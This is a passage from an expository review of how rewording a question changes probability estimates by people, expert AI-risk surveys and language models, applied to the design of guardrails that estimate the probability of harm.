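In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested whether the severity of an outcome changes how likely people judge it to be. They showed people an unambiguous picture of the probability and changed only what was at stake. People judged a controllable event to be more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was more neutral. Harris, Corner and Hahn explain that cautious people estimate high because underestimating could do more harm. Underestimating the chance that a child will eat a poisonous apple could be fatal, whereas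 overestimating it wastes some apples. If they are right, severity does not distort people's underlying beliefs, and the effect should weaken when nobody can act on the estimate.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, proposed instead that high stakes arouse people, who mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. If so, very good outcomes should seem more likely as well as very bad ones. De Molière and Harris (2016) repeated some of this work, both directly and with new materials, and their results did not support Vosgerau's explanation. The explanation based on the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating a risk has better support, but how large the effect would be for a harm definition remains unknown. These experiments held the probability fixed, whereas adding "seriously" to a definition makes the event rarer as well as worse.

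Grave harms may also seem common because they are memorable. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, people overestimated the frequency of some causes of death compared with others that were equally common. The researchers attributed such errors partly to how memorable the causes were and how often people encountered them.

Designers of a guardrail already build in caution about severe harms when they choose the threshold. If they set a low threshold for serious injury and the predictor also inflates its estimate because the injury is serious, they count severity twice and cannot tell how much extra caution the inflated estimate adds.

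### Noise and sampling

Costello and Watts explain many of these errors without supposing that people's beliefs break the rules of probability. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting the remembered episodes that contain it, and misreads each episode with a small probability d. If the count without errors would give P, the average estimate is

P + d − 2dP

This moves every estimate towards 50%, so rare events seem more common than they are. Slovic and colleagues also found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated how often common ones do.

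Suppose someone remembers 500 afternoons of tree work, of which ten ended in an injury and one of those in a serious injury, and misreads 5% of the episodes. Without errors, they would estimate the probability of injury at 2% and of serious injury at 0.2%. With errors, their estimates would average 6.8% and 5.2%. These averages are in the right order, but adding "seriously" lowers the log-odds by only 0.29, when it should lower them by 2.3. In about one attempt in ten, chance would also reverse the order, making serious injury seem more likely than injury.

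The same noise would make the 2026 rule almost ineffective. In the earlier example, the answer tripled the probability of serious injury from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which raised the log-odds by 1.10. After the noise, the average estimates are 0.0505 and 0.0514, and the log-odds rise by only about 0.02. Subtracting the log-odds removes an error that multiplies the odds, as in support theory. Here the error instead adds nearly the same amount to both probabilities, and for rare harms that amount is much larger than the difference between them.

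Noise also explains why separate estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole. With n parts, the average excess is (n − 1)d. If d is 0.05 and designers divide "someone is injured" into five kinds of injury, the five estimates will add up to an average of 20 percentage points more than a single estimate for "someone is injured".

Costello and Watts tested whether noise causes the biases in people's probability estimates. They added people's estimates for each of two events, then subtracted the estimate that both would happen and the estimate that at least one would. Probability theory requires the result to be zero. Noise distorts all four estimates, but the distortions should cancel on average. In two experiments, the averages were very close to zero even though the individual estimates were biased. This is hard to explain if people were only judging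 resemblance.

The Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) also starts from coherent beliefs, but replaces misreading with a small sample. A person imagines N cases, finds the event in k of them, and then corrects for having so few by estimating

(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β reflects a prior expectation that the probability is not extreme. With N at 20 and β at 1, someone who imagines no injuries at all will answer 1/22, or 4.5%. If the underlying beliefs are again 2% for injury and 0.2% for serious injury, neither will turn up in the sample about 64% of the time, and the person will give both the same 4.5%. This is the failure in which the estimate stays put although the event has changed. On average, the sampler's formula gives the same results as the noise model's, with d equal to β/(N + 2β).

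### "Crime" and "violent crime"

Suppose a man with a record of assault asks an AI how to find his former partner's address. If the designers change the harm definition from "the answer leads to a crime" to "the answer leads to a violent crime", the AI's estimate of the probability of harm should not rise.

Support theory allows "violent crime" to get a higher estimate than "crime". Its inequality limits how much support "crime" can have compared with its parts, but doesn't require "crime" to have as much support as "violent crime". The broader word might bring burglary and fraud to mind, for which the request is poor evidence, while "violent" points to an assault that fits the man's record. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute with nested events. Rewordings of the same event test it better, and the lower estimates after untypical examples count against its original form. *A note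 on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, provides further evidence against that form by showing that the estimates for the parts of an event can add up to less than 1. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski note that this happened even with only two alternatives, where the formula requires a total of 1. The noise model also predicts a total of 1 on average in that case.

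In the simple noise model, the average estimate for "violent crime" cannot exceed the average for "crime". Noise multiplies the gap between the two averages by 1 − 2d, and at most half of individual comparisons come out in the wrong order. The group averages for the flood, the diplomatic break and the murder with a motive are therefore hard to explain with this model, as are fallacy rates above 80%. Costello and Watts attribute the highest rates to flaws in the experiments, and they accept that the 50% limit depends on an unrealistic assumption that people misread broad and narrow events equally often. Dropping that assumption could account for the averages too, but it would make the prediction less definite. Same-event rewordings are harder to explain, because the model has only one record for each event and so includes nothing that would make a mention of horses change the answer.

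The Bayesian sampler predicts a small average fall, with many ties. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater explain reversed averages by supposing that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, which leaves those estimates closer to 50%. If a person drew 20 samples for "crime" and 10 for "violent crime", with β at 1 and underlying beliefs of 2% and 0.2%, the average estimates would be 6.4% and 8.5%. This prediction depends on whether people treat "violent crime" as a conjunction or as a single familiar category, which is an open question. Like the noise model, the basic sampler also has difficulty with rewordings that describe the same event. *Where do hypotheses come from?*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, accounts for these with a related model in which people generate only some of the possible cases, starting from any that the question mentions. The model predicts that unpacking can raise or lower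 estimates depending on how typical the examples are, and the paper's experiments produced both effects.

The accounts also differ on what would happen if someone answered the same question many times and averaged the answers. Under the simple noise model, the average for "violent crime" would end up at or below the average for "crime", with both still too high. If the description changes the evidence that comes to mind, the average for "violent crime" could stay above the average for "crime" however many answers were averaged.

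## Surveys and forecasts by experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Nearly all of them received one of three questions asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit, partly to test how much the wording affected the answers.

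| Cause and time limit | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column comes from the 2025 journal version of the same paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In the main text, they describe the 51% as people who answered more than 10%. But if the median answer to the second question was 10%, at most half of the people who answered it can have gone higher. The 51% must therefore include people who answered exactly 10%, and the abstract describes it that way.

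Extinction caused by losing control of an advanced AI system is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it should not get a higher probability, but in 2023 it did on all three measures. It also got a higher mean in a smaller 2022 survey, with 20.5% for "human inability to control" (162 people) and 15.7% for "future AI advances" (149 people). If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one in 2023 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to a standard test. The figure for the 2022 gap is about 8%, which would be weak evidence alone.

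The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People favour round numbers, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% even though the share of people answering 10% or more rose by only about four percentage points.

### What a comparison between groups can show

No researcher answered more than one of these questions, so the survey cannot show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But the questions were allocated at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs, apart from chance differences. If every researcher would have given the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one, the second group's mean could not have been higher, except by chance. Some researchers would therefore have broken the rule for nested events if they had answered both questions independently. The gap in the last column requires only about 4% of researchers to put the narrower event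 at 10% or more and the broader one below 10%.

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean estimate from 16.2% to 14.4%, which is the correct direction. This doesn't establish that the researchers' estimates were coherent, because some might have raised theirs while others lowered theirs by more, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Mentioning the loss of control may have raised the estimates by suggesting how extinction could happen, much as adding a motive made a murder seem more likely in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Some researchers may instead have taken the question to mean "if humans could not control advanced AI, how likely would extinction be?" The answer to that is a conditional probability, which can reasonably be higher than the answer to the first question. The survey data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

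A fourth question asked all participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because the last category also covers other disasters, and the question assumes that such machines will arrive, the answers should be at least as high as those about extinction, unless AI is likely to cause extinction before it reaches that level. The mean for that category was only 9%, and 38% of participants gave it 10% or more. Dividing a fixed total among five outcomes probably lowered the figure, since people's separate estimates tend to add up to more than 100%.

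Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent with each other and with the answers to the general question. That is fair for judging whether AI researchers take the risk seriously, but less reassuring for anyone who had to set a threshold between 9% and 16%. Because each participant answered the general question and usually one about extinction, and the anonymised data are public, someone could look for inconsistencies within each person's answers.

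### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap in the survey is between forecasts for two descriptions of machines that outperform people. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Under both definitions, participants were to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The years below are those by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

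| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Full automation should then be at least as probable by any given year as high-level machine intelligence. But in the 2023 forecasts, the probability of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% in 2047, while the probability of full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and is still below 50% in 2047.

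Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the gap is weaker evidence about the effect of wording alone than its size suggests. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about the jobs hardest to automate could have led them to give later dates. Some participants may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption.

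In a cleaner comparison, the definition stayed the same and only the form of the answer changed. Half of the participants were given fixed years and estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone by each one. The others were given fixed probabilities and estimated the year for each. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Estimating a harm predicate with a time limit means giving a probability by a fixed date, which made events seem further off in these surveys.

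In the survey, participants rated how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of them saw a definition with an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Because these were ratings of priority rather than probabilities, the result is limited evidence of how examples affect estimates of risk.

The 2023 survey is still the latest round in the 2025 journal version, and newer answers to similar questions come from other groups. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the "future AI advances" question to people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked people to assume that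 AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven probability ranges as answers. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The added assumption, the choice of audience, the answer ranges and more than two years of progress in AI may all have contributed to the difference.

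### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, found that changing the form of the answer had a much larger effect. In 2022 it ran a tournament on the risks of global catastrophe, and for comparison it surveyed 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause human extinction by then.

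The institute then surveyed the same group again and gave them a list of reference risks, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

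For AI, the second figure is 600,000 times smaller, a fall of 13.3 in log-odds. By comparison, narrowing a definition from all road casualties in Great Britain to those killed or seriously injured lowers the log-odds of a rare event by about 1.5. The graduates' estimates moved about nine times as far, although the event they were estimating was the same.

The institute changed the answer format and the reference risks at the same time, so it is unclear from the result how much each contributed. In a follow-up, the institute removed the smallest reference risks from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained, which suggests that the list influenced their answers. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, and used the list to decide which number to give.

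Format also matters when people read about risks. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than 5 in every 100. If "1 in 1,000" also sounds more alarming than "0.1%", someone who wants to express a small risk will give a smaller probability when using the "1 in X" format. That would push estimates in the direction the institute found, though it seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold difference. Readers can also mistake a larger denominator for a larger risk, according to the same article, and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500.

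Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction against past cases, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Karger's colleagues are testing answer formats on risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities, but Karger did not yet know whether that finding would hold. A guardrail's designers face a similar problem, because a threshold of 1% means little if the estimate could be 2% or 1 in 30 million depending on how they ask for it.

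### Broader catastrophes and longer periods

The tournament's main participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts about world events, and experts on the various risks. They estimated the probability of extinction and of catastrophe, a broader category that covers any event in which at least 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period.

| Risk by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
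|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1% |
| From AI | 12% | 3% | 2% | 0.38% |

Every pair of forecasts is in the right order. The two events lie on a single scale of severity, as the running times did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and the participants forecast both. The organisers also spent about six months writing definitions, because people had used "risk from AI" in earlier discussions to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. Their definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long. The definitions probably helped, but the tournament had no comparison group that was given only a one-line description.

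The figures also imply that the groups held different views about severity. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives 25% for the AI experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The difference is wider for all causes combined, at 30% and 11%. These ratios come from group figures, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals believed. They are comparable to the share of injuries that are serious, and two coherent forecasters can disagree about them.

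A later project by the institute brought together 22 people with more extreme views. Those concerned about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, adding cases where AI at least halved the human population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The concerned group's estimate rose to 40% and the sceptics' to 30%, increases of 0.7 and 6.1 in log-odds.

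Both groups' estimates were coherent. The sceptics thought AI would probably take longer to become dangerous, so extending the time limit changed their estimates far more than the other group's.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

A few words in the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened, can change what a forecast means, as a dispute about another of the institute's surveys shows. The institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, one of them "rapid", and asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each as the best match for the state of AI. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the scenario's probability.

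One objection was that "best match" describes a broader event than the scenario itself. If AI met only half the description of rapid progress, the rapid scenario might still be the closest of the three. In a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the critic who raised this says that the institute quickly accepted the objection.

The second objection, which appears in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), was that a forecast of how many people will choose a scenario is not a forecast of how likely it is. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of clearly rapid progress, in which case 95% of the panel would choose that scenario, and expects 15% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is

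0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23%

Another panelist could also forecast 23% while believing that rapid progress had a 40% chance, if they expected half of the panel to recognise it when it happened and 5% to choose it when it didn't. These numbers are invented, but nobody can work back from 23% to a panelist's probability of rapid progress without knowing how that panelist expected the others to answer.

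A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the corrected wording, which describes the same figure as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Asking experts to predict the panel's answers lets organisers score and reward the predictions even when there is no agreed test of whether progress was rapid.

The same confusion could arise in a guardrail. "Reviewers judge that the answer caused harm" and "the answer caused harm" define different events, because reviewers can miss harm or find it where there was none. Developers who train a predictor on reviewers' verdicts might get good estimates of how likely reviewers are to judge that an answer caused harm, while their harm definition refers to whether it did.

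### Expertise and practice

Knowing a subject evidently does not remove the effects of wording. The AI researchers' estimates about their own field changed with the cause named in the question and the form of the answer, and professional analysts committed the conjunction fallacy when answering Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting questions. But most AI researchers have no particular training in forecasting, so people who practise it might do better.

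The tournament provides some indirect support for this. Superforecasters and experts gave nearly identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. They could evidently use very small numbers when they had historical data, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI was probably not just the smallest figure that came to mind.

*Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 of the tournament's questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups did substantially better than educated members of the public. Their accuracy limits how much wording can matter, because if two wordings of one question produced very different estimates, at least one estimate would be badly wrong. This argument applies only to the kinds of question on which forecasters have shown their accuracy,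 which do not include extinction.

Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may make them less influenced by reference risks than the college graduates were. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. If experience with small probabilities lowered estimates as the list did, these researchers would be expected to give lower ones. This pattern is weak evidence, since people already worried about AI are likely to spend more time thinking about it.

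Familiarity with the subject seemed to make people's estimates more stable at the Harvard talk. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the audience had heard about an hour of argument and discussion, and someone who resists an argument may still respond to a change of wording.

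A more direct test would ask superforecasters and experts the same questions both in percentages and beside the reference risks. In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet done this.

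## Language models asked about the same event in different words

Researchers can ask a language model the same question in many wordings and compare the answers directly, because a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember its earlier answers, as a person may. In most such tests, the answers differ more across wordings than they would if the same wording were repeated. The size of the difference depends on the model, the kind of rewording and how researchers obtain the probability from the model.

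### Two ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability estimate from a model is to ask for a number. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told models to reply only with a probability between 0 and 1. The model generates this number as it does any other text, so it may give a different one on the next attempt unless the user turns its randomness down.

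The other method uses the scores behind the text. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. A developer can end the prompt with a question, look up the scores for "yes" and "no", and ignore all the other tokens. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, trained a family of models for this purpose, using a letter for each possible answer. With two possible answers, the log-odds of "yes" are

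(z<sub>yes</sub> − z<sub>no</sub>) / T

where z is a token's score and T is a constant that developers adjust so that the probabilities match how often the answers turn out to be right. If T is 1 and a rewording raises the score of "yes" by 0.5, an estimate of 0.7% becomes 1.1%, enough to cross a 1% threshold.

With either method, the model computes its answer from the exact words of the prompt, so two descriptions of the same event can produce different results. Training can bring the results closer together. Zhuang and colleagues took questions with several possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and asked models a separate yes-or-no question about each answer. The probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. The total was off by an average of 0.25 in their smallest model, which had 0.8 billion parameters, and 0.04 in their largest, which had 27 billion. An error of four percentage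 points would still matter for a guardrail with a 1% threshold.

The probabilities that models state are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was usually a multiple of five. Some experiments accept only whole percentages, so a model can't report different probabilities for a harm it puts at 0.1% and one it puts at 0.4%.

The form of the request also affects the estimate. Jhang asked models either for one probability or for five possible probabilities with weights, and took the weighted average of the five. In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the second method reduced the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95%, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. This could help when a model is too sure of itself, but it could make estimates for rare harms worse by moving them away from the very low values that are correct.

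### Early tests with paraphrases and negations

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. They asked each of 104 questions in several wordings and recorded the largest gap between any two estimates. For another 175 questions, they also asked the opposite question and recorded how far the two probabilities were from adding up to 1.

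| Model | Paraphrases: average gap | Paraphrases: gap above 0.2 | Negations: average gap | Negations: gap above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.21 | 30.8% | 0.34 | 52.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.13 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 10.9% |

When the researchers repeated exactly the same question four times, chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the paraphrase gaps above 0.2. Some of the rest may come from imperfect paraphrases. In one of their examples, the original question is whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", and the paraphrase is whether this will happen "before 2035". A strict reader could answer the two questions differently.

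Fluri and colleagues also tested a smaller language model that they had fine-tuned to predict whether a court case involved a human rights violation. When they paraphrased one randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if it had been close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its predictions of no violation reversed, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation did. A guardrail could therefore pass a test with random paraphrases and still be vulnerable to someone who searches for wording that changes its prediction.

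Zhu and Griffiths tested whether models' probability estimates for the parts of an event add up to their estimate for the whole. "A or B" is the same event as "A, or B without A", so P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) should be zero. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, and four models from OpenAI and Meta. The models' errors resembled those of people, and the larger models' sums were closer to zero but did not reach it. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian sampler as an explanation, although the noise model fits their data about equally well.

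Paleka and colleagues later applied their betting score to o1-mini, an early reasoning model that works through its answers in writing. It still exceeded the score's tolerance for small inconsistencies on 56% of the paraphrase checks and 58% of the negation checks for questions from forecasting websites. For questions written from news articles, the figures were 53% and 52%.

Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes both. Among the forecasters they compared, those with worse paraphrase scores tended to be less accurate on the website questions, with a correlation of 0.57, but the correlation was only 0.13 on the news questions. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

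### OptimismBench

The most detailed recent test concerns negation. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, small businesses and exercise routines. They asked 16 models from eight providers for the probability that each would turn out well and, in a separate query, the probability that it would not. Each model answered every question five or ten times. One scenario describes a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. GPT-5.4 gave 72% for passing the exam and 20% for not passing. Cho and Koshiyama's measure is

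skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent, so the skew for the exam is 72 − 80 = −8. They call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive averages, the highest being +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two negative averages belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. All 16 differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

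The labels are misleading, because the formula is the same as

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping success and failure leaves the skew unchanged. A model that gave every even chance a 70% probability of success and a 30% probability of failure would be thoroughly optimistic, and its skew would be zero. A positive skew means that the model gives too much probability, in total, to the outcomes named in the two questions. The average answers for six of the models make the difference clear:

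| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

These figures come from a smaller run, so GPT-5.4's skew is slightly below the +10.0 in the main results. GPT-5.4, Haiku and Gemini Pro all gave failure a higher average probability than success, yet the benchmark classes them as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this problem for GPT-5.4-mini and attribute its positive skew to the model inflating both answers. The total is more useful than the skew for choosing the wording of a harm predicate, because it measures how much a model's answer depends on which of two opposite outcomes the question names.

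Haiku's skew averaged 6.1, with a standard deviation of 11.7 across scenarios. If the skew followed a bell curve, Haiku's two answers would have added up to less than 100 in about three scenarios out of ten. A guardrail's designers therefore could not correct such a model by subtracting 6.1 from every estimate.

The skew did not come from the details of the instructions, since its direction stayed the same across three versions of them. The direction also stayed the same when the amount of randomness changed, and writing about "you" or "a friend" instead of a third person changed the results by less than two points. When seventeen models answered in six languages, a given model's skew varied little between languages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 7.2 points between models. This is only partly reassuring about translated harm definitions, because a model could give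 much higher estimates in Korean than in English and still have the same skew in both.

Cho and Koshiyama also changed the facts in the scenarios. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points depending on whether they added one encouraging sentence or one discouraging sentence. Its skew is about half as large, even though the scenario is the same for both questions.

### Stated rates and further training

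The skew disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. Every model gave answers that added up correctly on 15 control questions, which covered events such as drawing a heart from a pack of cards or getting into a course that accepts 25% of applicants. The models can evidently subtract from 100 when they are given the number. They make errors when they have to work out a probability from a description, as a guardrail would have to do for most requests.

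Cho and Koshiyama next compared 11 base models, trained only to predict text, with chat versions of the same models, which developers had trained further.

| Family | Pairs | Change in skew from base to chat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 | Qwen3-4B: +0.4 to −15.5 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 | Llama-3.1-8B: +1.9 to +21.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 | Gemma-2-2b: −17.5 to +36.0 |
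| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 | Mistral-Small-24B: +8.0 to +5.2 |

All five Qwen pairs moved down and all four Llama pairs moved up, so the effect of further training seems to depend on how each developer does it. The exact sizes of the shifts are less certain because the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and two of the Llama base models about 60% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama offer guesses about which parts of the training are responsible but did not test them.

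Llama-3.1-8B had almost no skew before its chat training and a large skew afterwards. Fine-tuning a language model into a short-term guardrail would add another round of this kind of training, so developers could not learn how the finished guardrail behaves from a wording test on the original model.

### "Harm occurs" and "no harm occurs"

Designers could ask a model for the probability that "harm occurs", or ask for the probability that "no harm occurs" and subtract it from 100%. The first estimate minus the second equals the model's skew, so asking about harm directly gives a higher estimate if the skew is positive and a lower one if it is negative.

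Suppose a guardrail uses a model whose skew is always +10 points, close to GPT-5.4's average, and that the model puts the probability of harm at 20% if the guardrail withholds an answer and 30% if it releases it. Asked about "no harm", the same model would answer 90% and 80%. With an absolute threshold of 25% and α at 0.7, the verdicts would be:

| Wording | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Absolute rule | Rise in log-odds | Log-odds rule |
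|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harm occurs" | 20% | 30% | block | 0.54 | release |
| "no harm occurs", subtracted from 100% | 10% | 20% | release | 0.81 | withhold |

Changing the wording reverses both verdicts, in opposite directions. The subtraction in the log-odds rule does not cancel the skew, because the skew, like the noise in Costello and Watts's model, adds to both probabilities instead of multiplying the odds.

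Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios in which a reasonable estimate would lie between 20% and 80%. These probabilities are much higher than most guardrails would deal with, and the skew may not be the same for rare harms. If a model puts the probability of harm at 1%, it can put the probability of no harm at 100% at most, so its skew cannot exceed +1. A negative skew can be larger. If a model with Sonnet's average skew put the probability of harm at 1%, it would put the probability of no harm at 91.3%, which implies an 8.7% probability of harm. It is not known whether any model does this with rare harms, but the same method could test it.

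In Cho and Koshiyama's published examples, the bad outcome is always the one with "not" in it, as in "does not pass", so the experiment can't separate a model's response to bad outcomes from its response to negation. This doesn't affect the total. But with harm, the good outcome is the negated one, "no harm", so it is hard to predict which of the two harm estimates would be closer to the truth.

### Framing compared with ordinary paraphrase

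Any rewording may change a model's answer, so a study of loaded wording needs to compare it with neutral paraphrases. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, made this comparison for choices between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal judgments and conflicts between personal obligations. They reworded each case in three ways: by describing the situation in terms of particular values, by stressing the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other, and by making one option more vivid. These are the averages for three models with seven or eight billion parameters:

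| Change in wording | Choice changed after framing | Choice changed after neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 41% | 20% |
| Short or long term | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

Neutral paraphrases alone changed about a fifth of choices or more in two of the comparisons. Vivid wording had no additional effect, which weakly suggests that a graphic harm definition would not inflate estimates. The effect of values looks large, but some of these rewordings arguably changed the facts. In one example, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader told that an idea is contested has less reason to think it harmful, so choosing differently is not clearly an error.

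Hwang and colleagues also designed each framing to favour the option that the model had not chosen, so their results are closer to the effect of deliberate persuasion than to that of a drafter's accidental wording. They report similar patterns in larger models and in commercial ones. All of these results concern choices, and a tiny shift in probability can change a choice if the two options were almost evenly matched.

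### Equivalent probabilities in advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) kept the facts more strictly constant. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and consumer rights, and worded the same probability in different ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models recommended for or against the action or said they were uncertain.

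The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% switched between yes and no. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and advised against the action when it read the chance of failure. The models also rated the action as riskier when they read the chance of failure, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. In a smaller set of scenarios rewritten in a conversational style, answers disagreed substantially more between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

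Stating the probability removed the skew in OptimismBench, but it does not make a model's advice consistent. A model can repeat a 25% probability correctly and still give different advice when told of a 25% chance of success than when told of a 75% chance of failure. A guardrail that asks a model whether a risk is acceptable is exposed to this source of inconsistency. Having the model supply only the probability, and using ordinary software to compare it with the threshold, could avoid the problem.

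The difference in risk ratings was largest, at 0.54 points, when the chance of success was 20%, and fell to 0.11 points at 80%. If the trend continued, the wording would matter even less for actions that almost always succeed, but the experiment did not test chances above 80%.

### Facts and hearsay

The description of the situation can be reworded, as well as the definition of harm. Jhang gave models an everyday situation and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. He introduced the added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With "Here is something else you learned", the models moved their estimates by an average of 16 to 29 points in the right direction. With "Someone said that", 13 of the 15 combinations of model and settings moved less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

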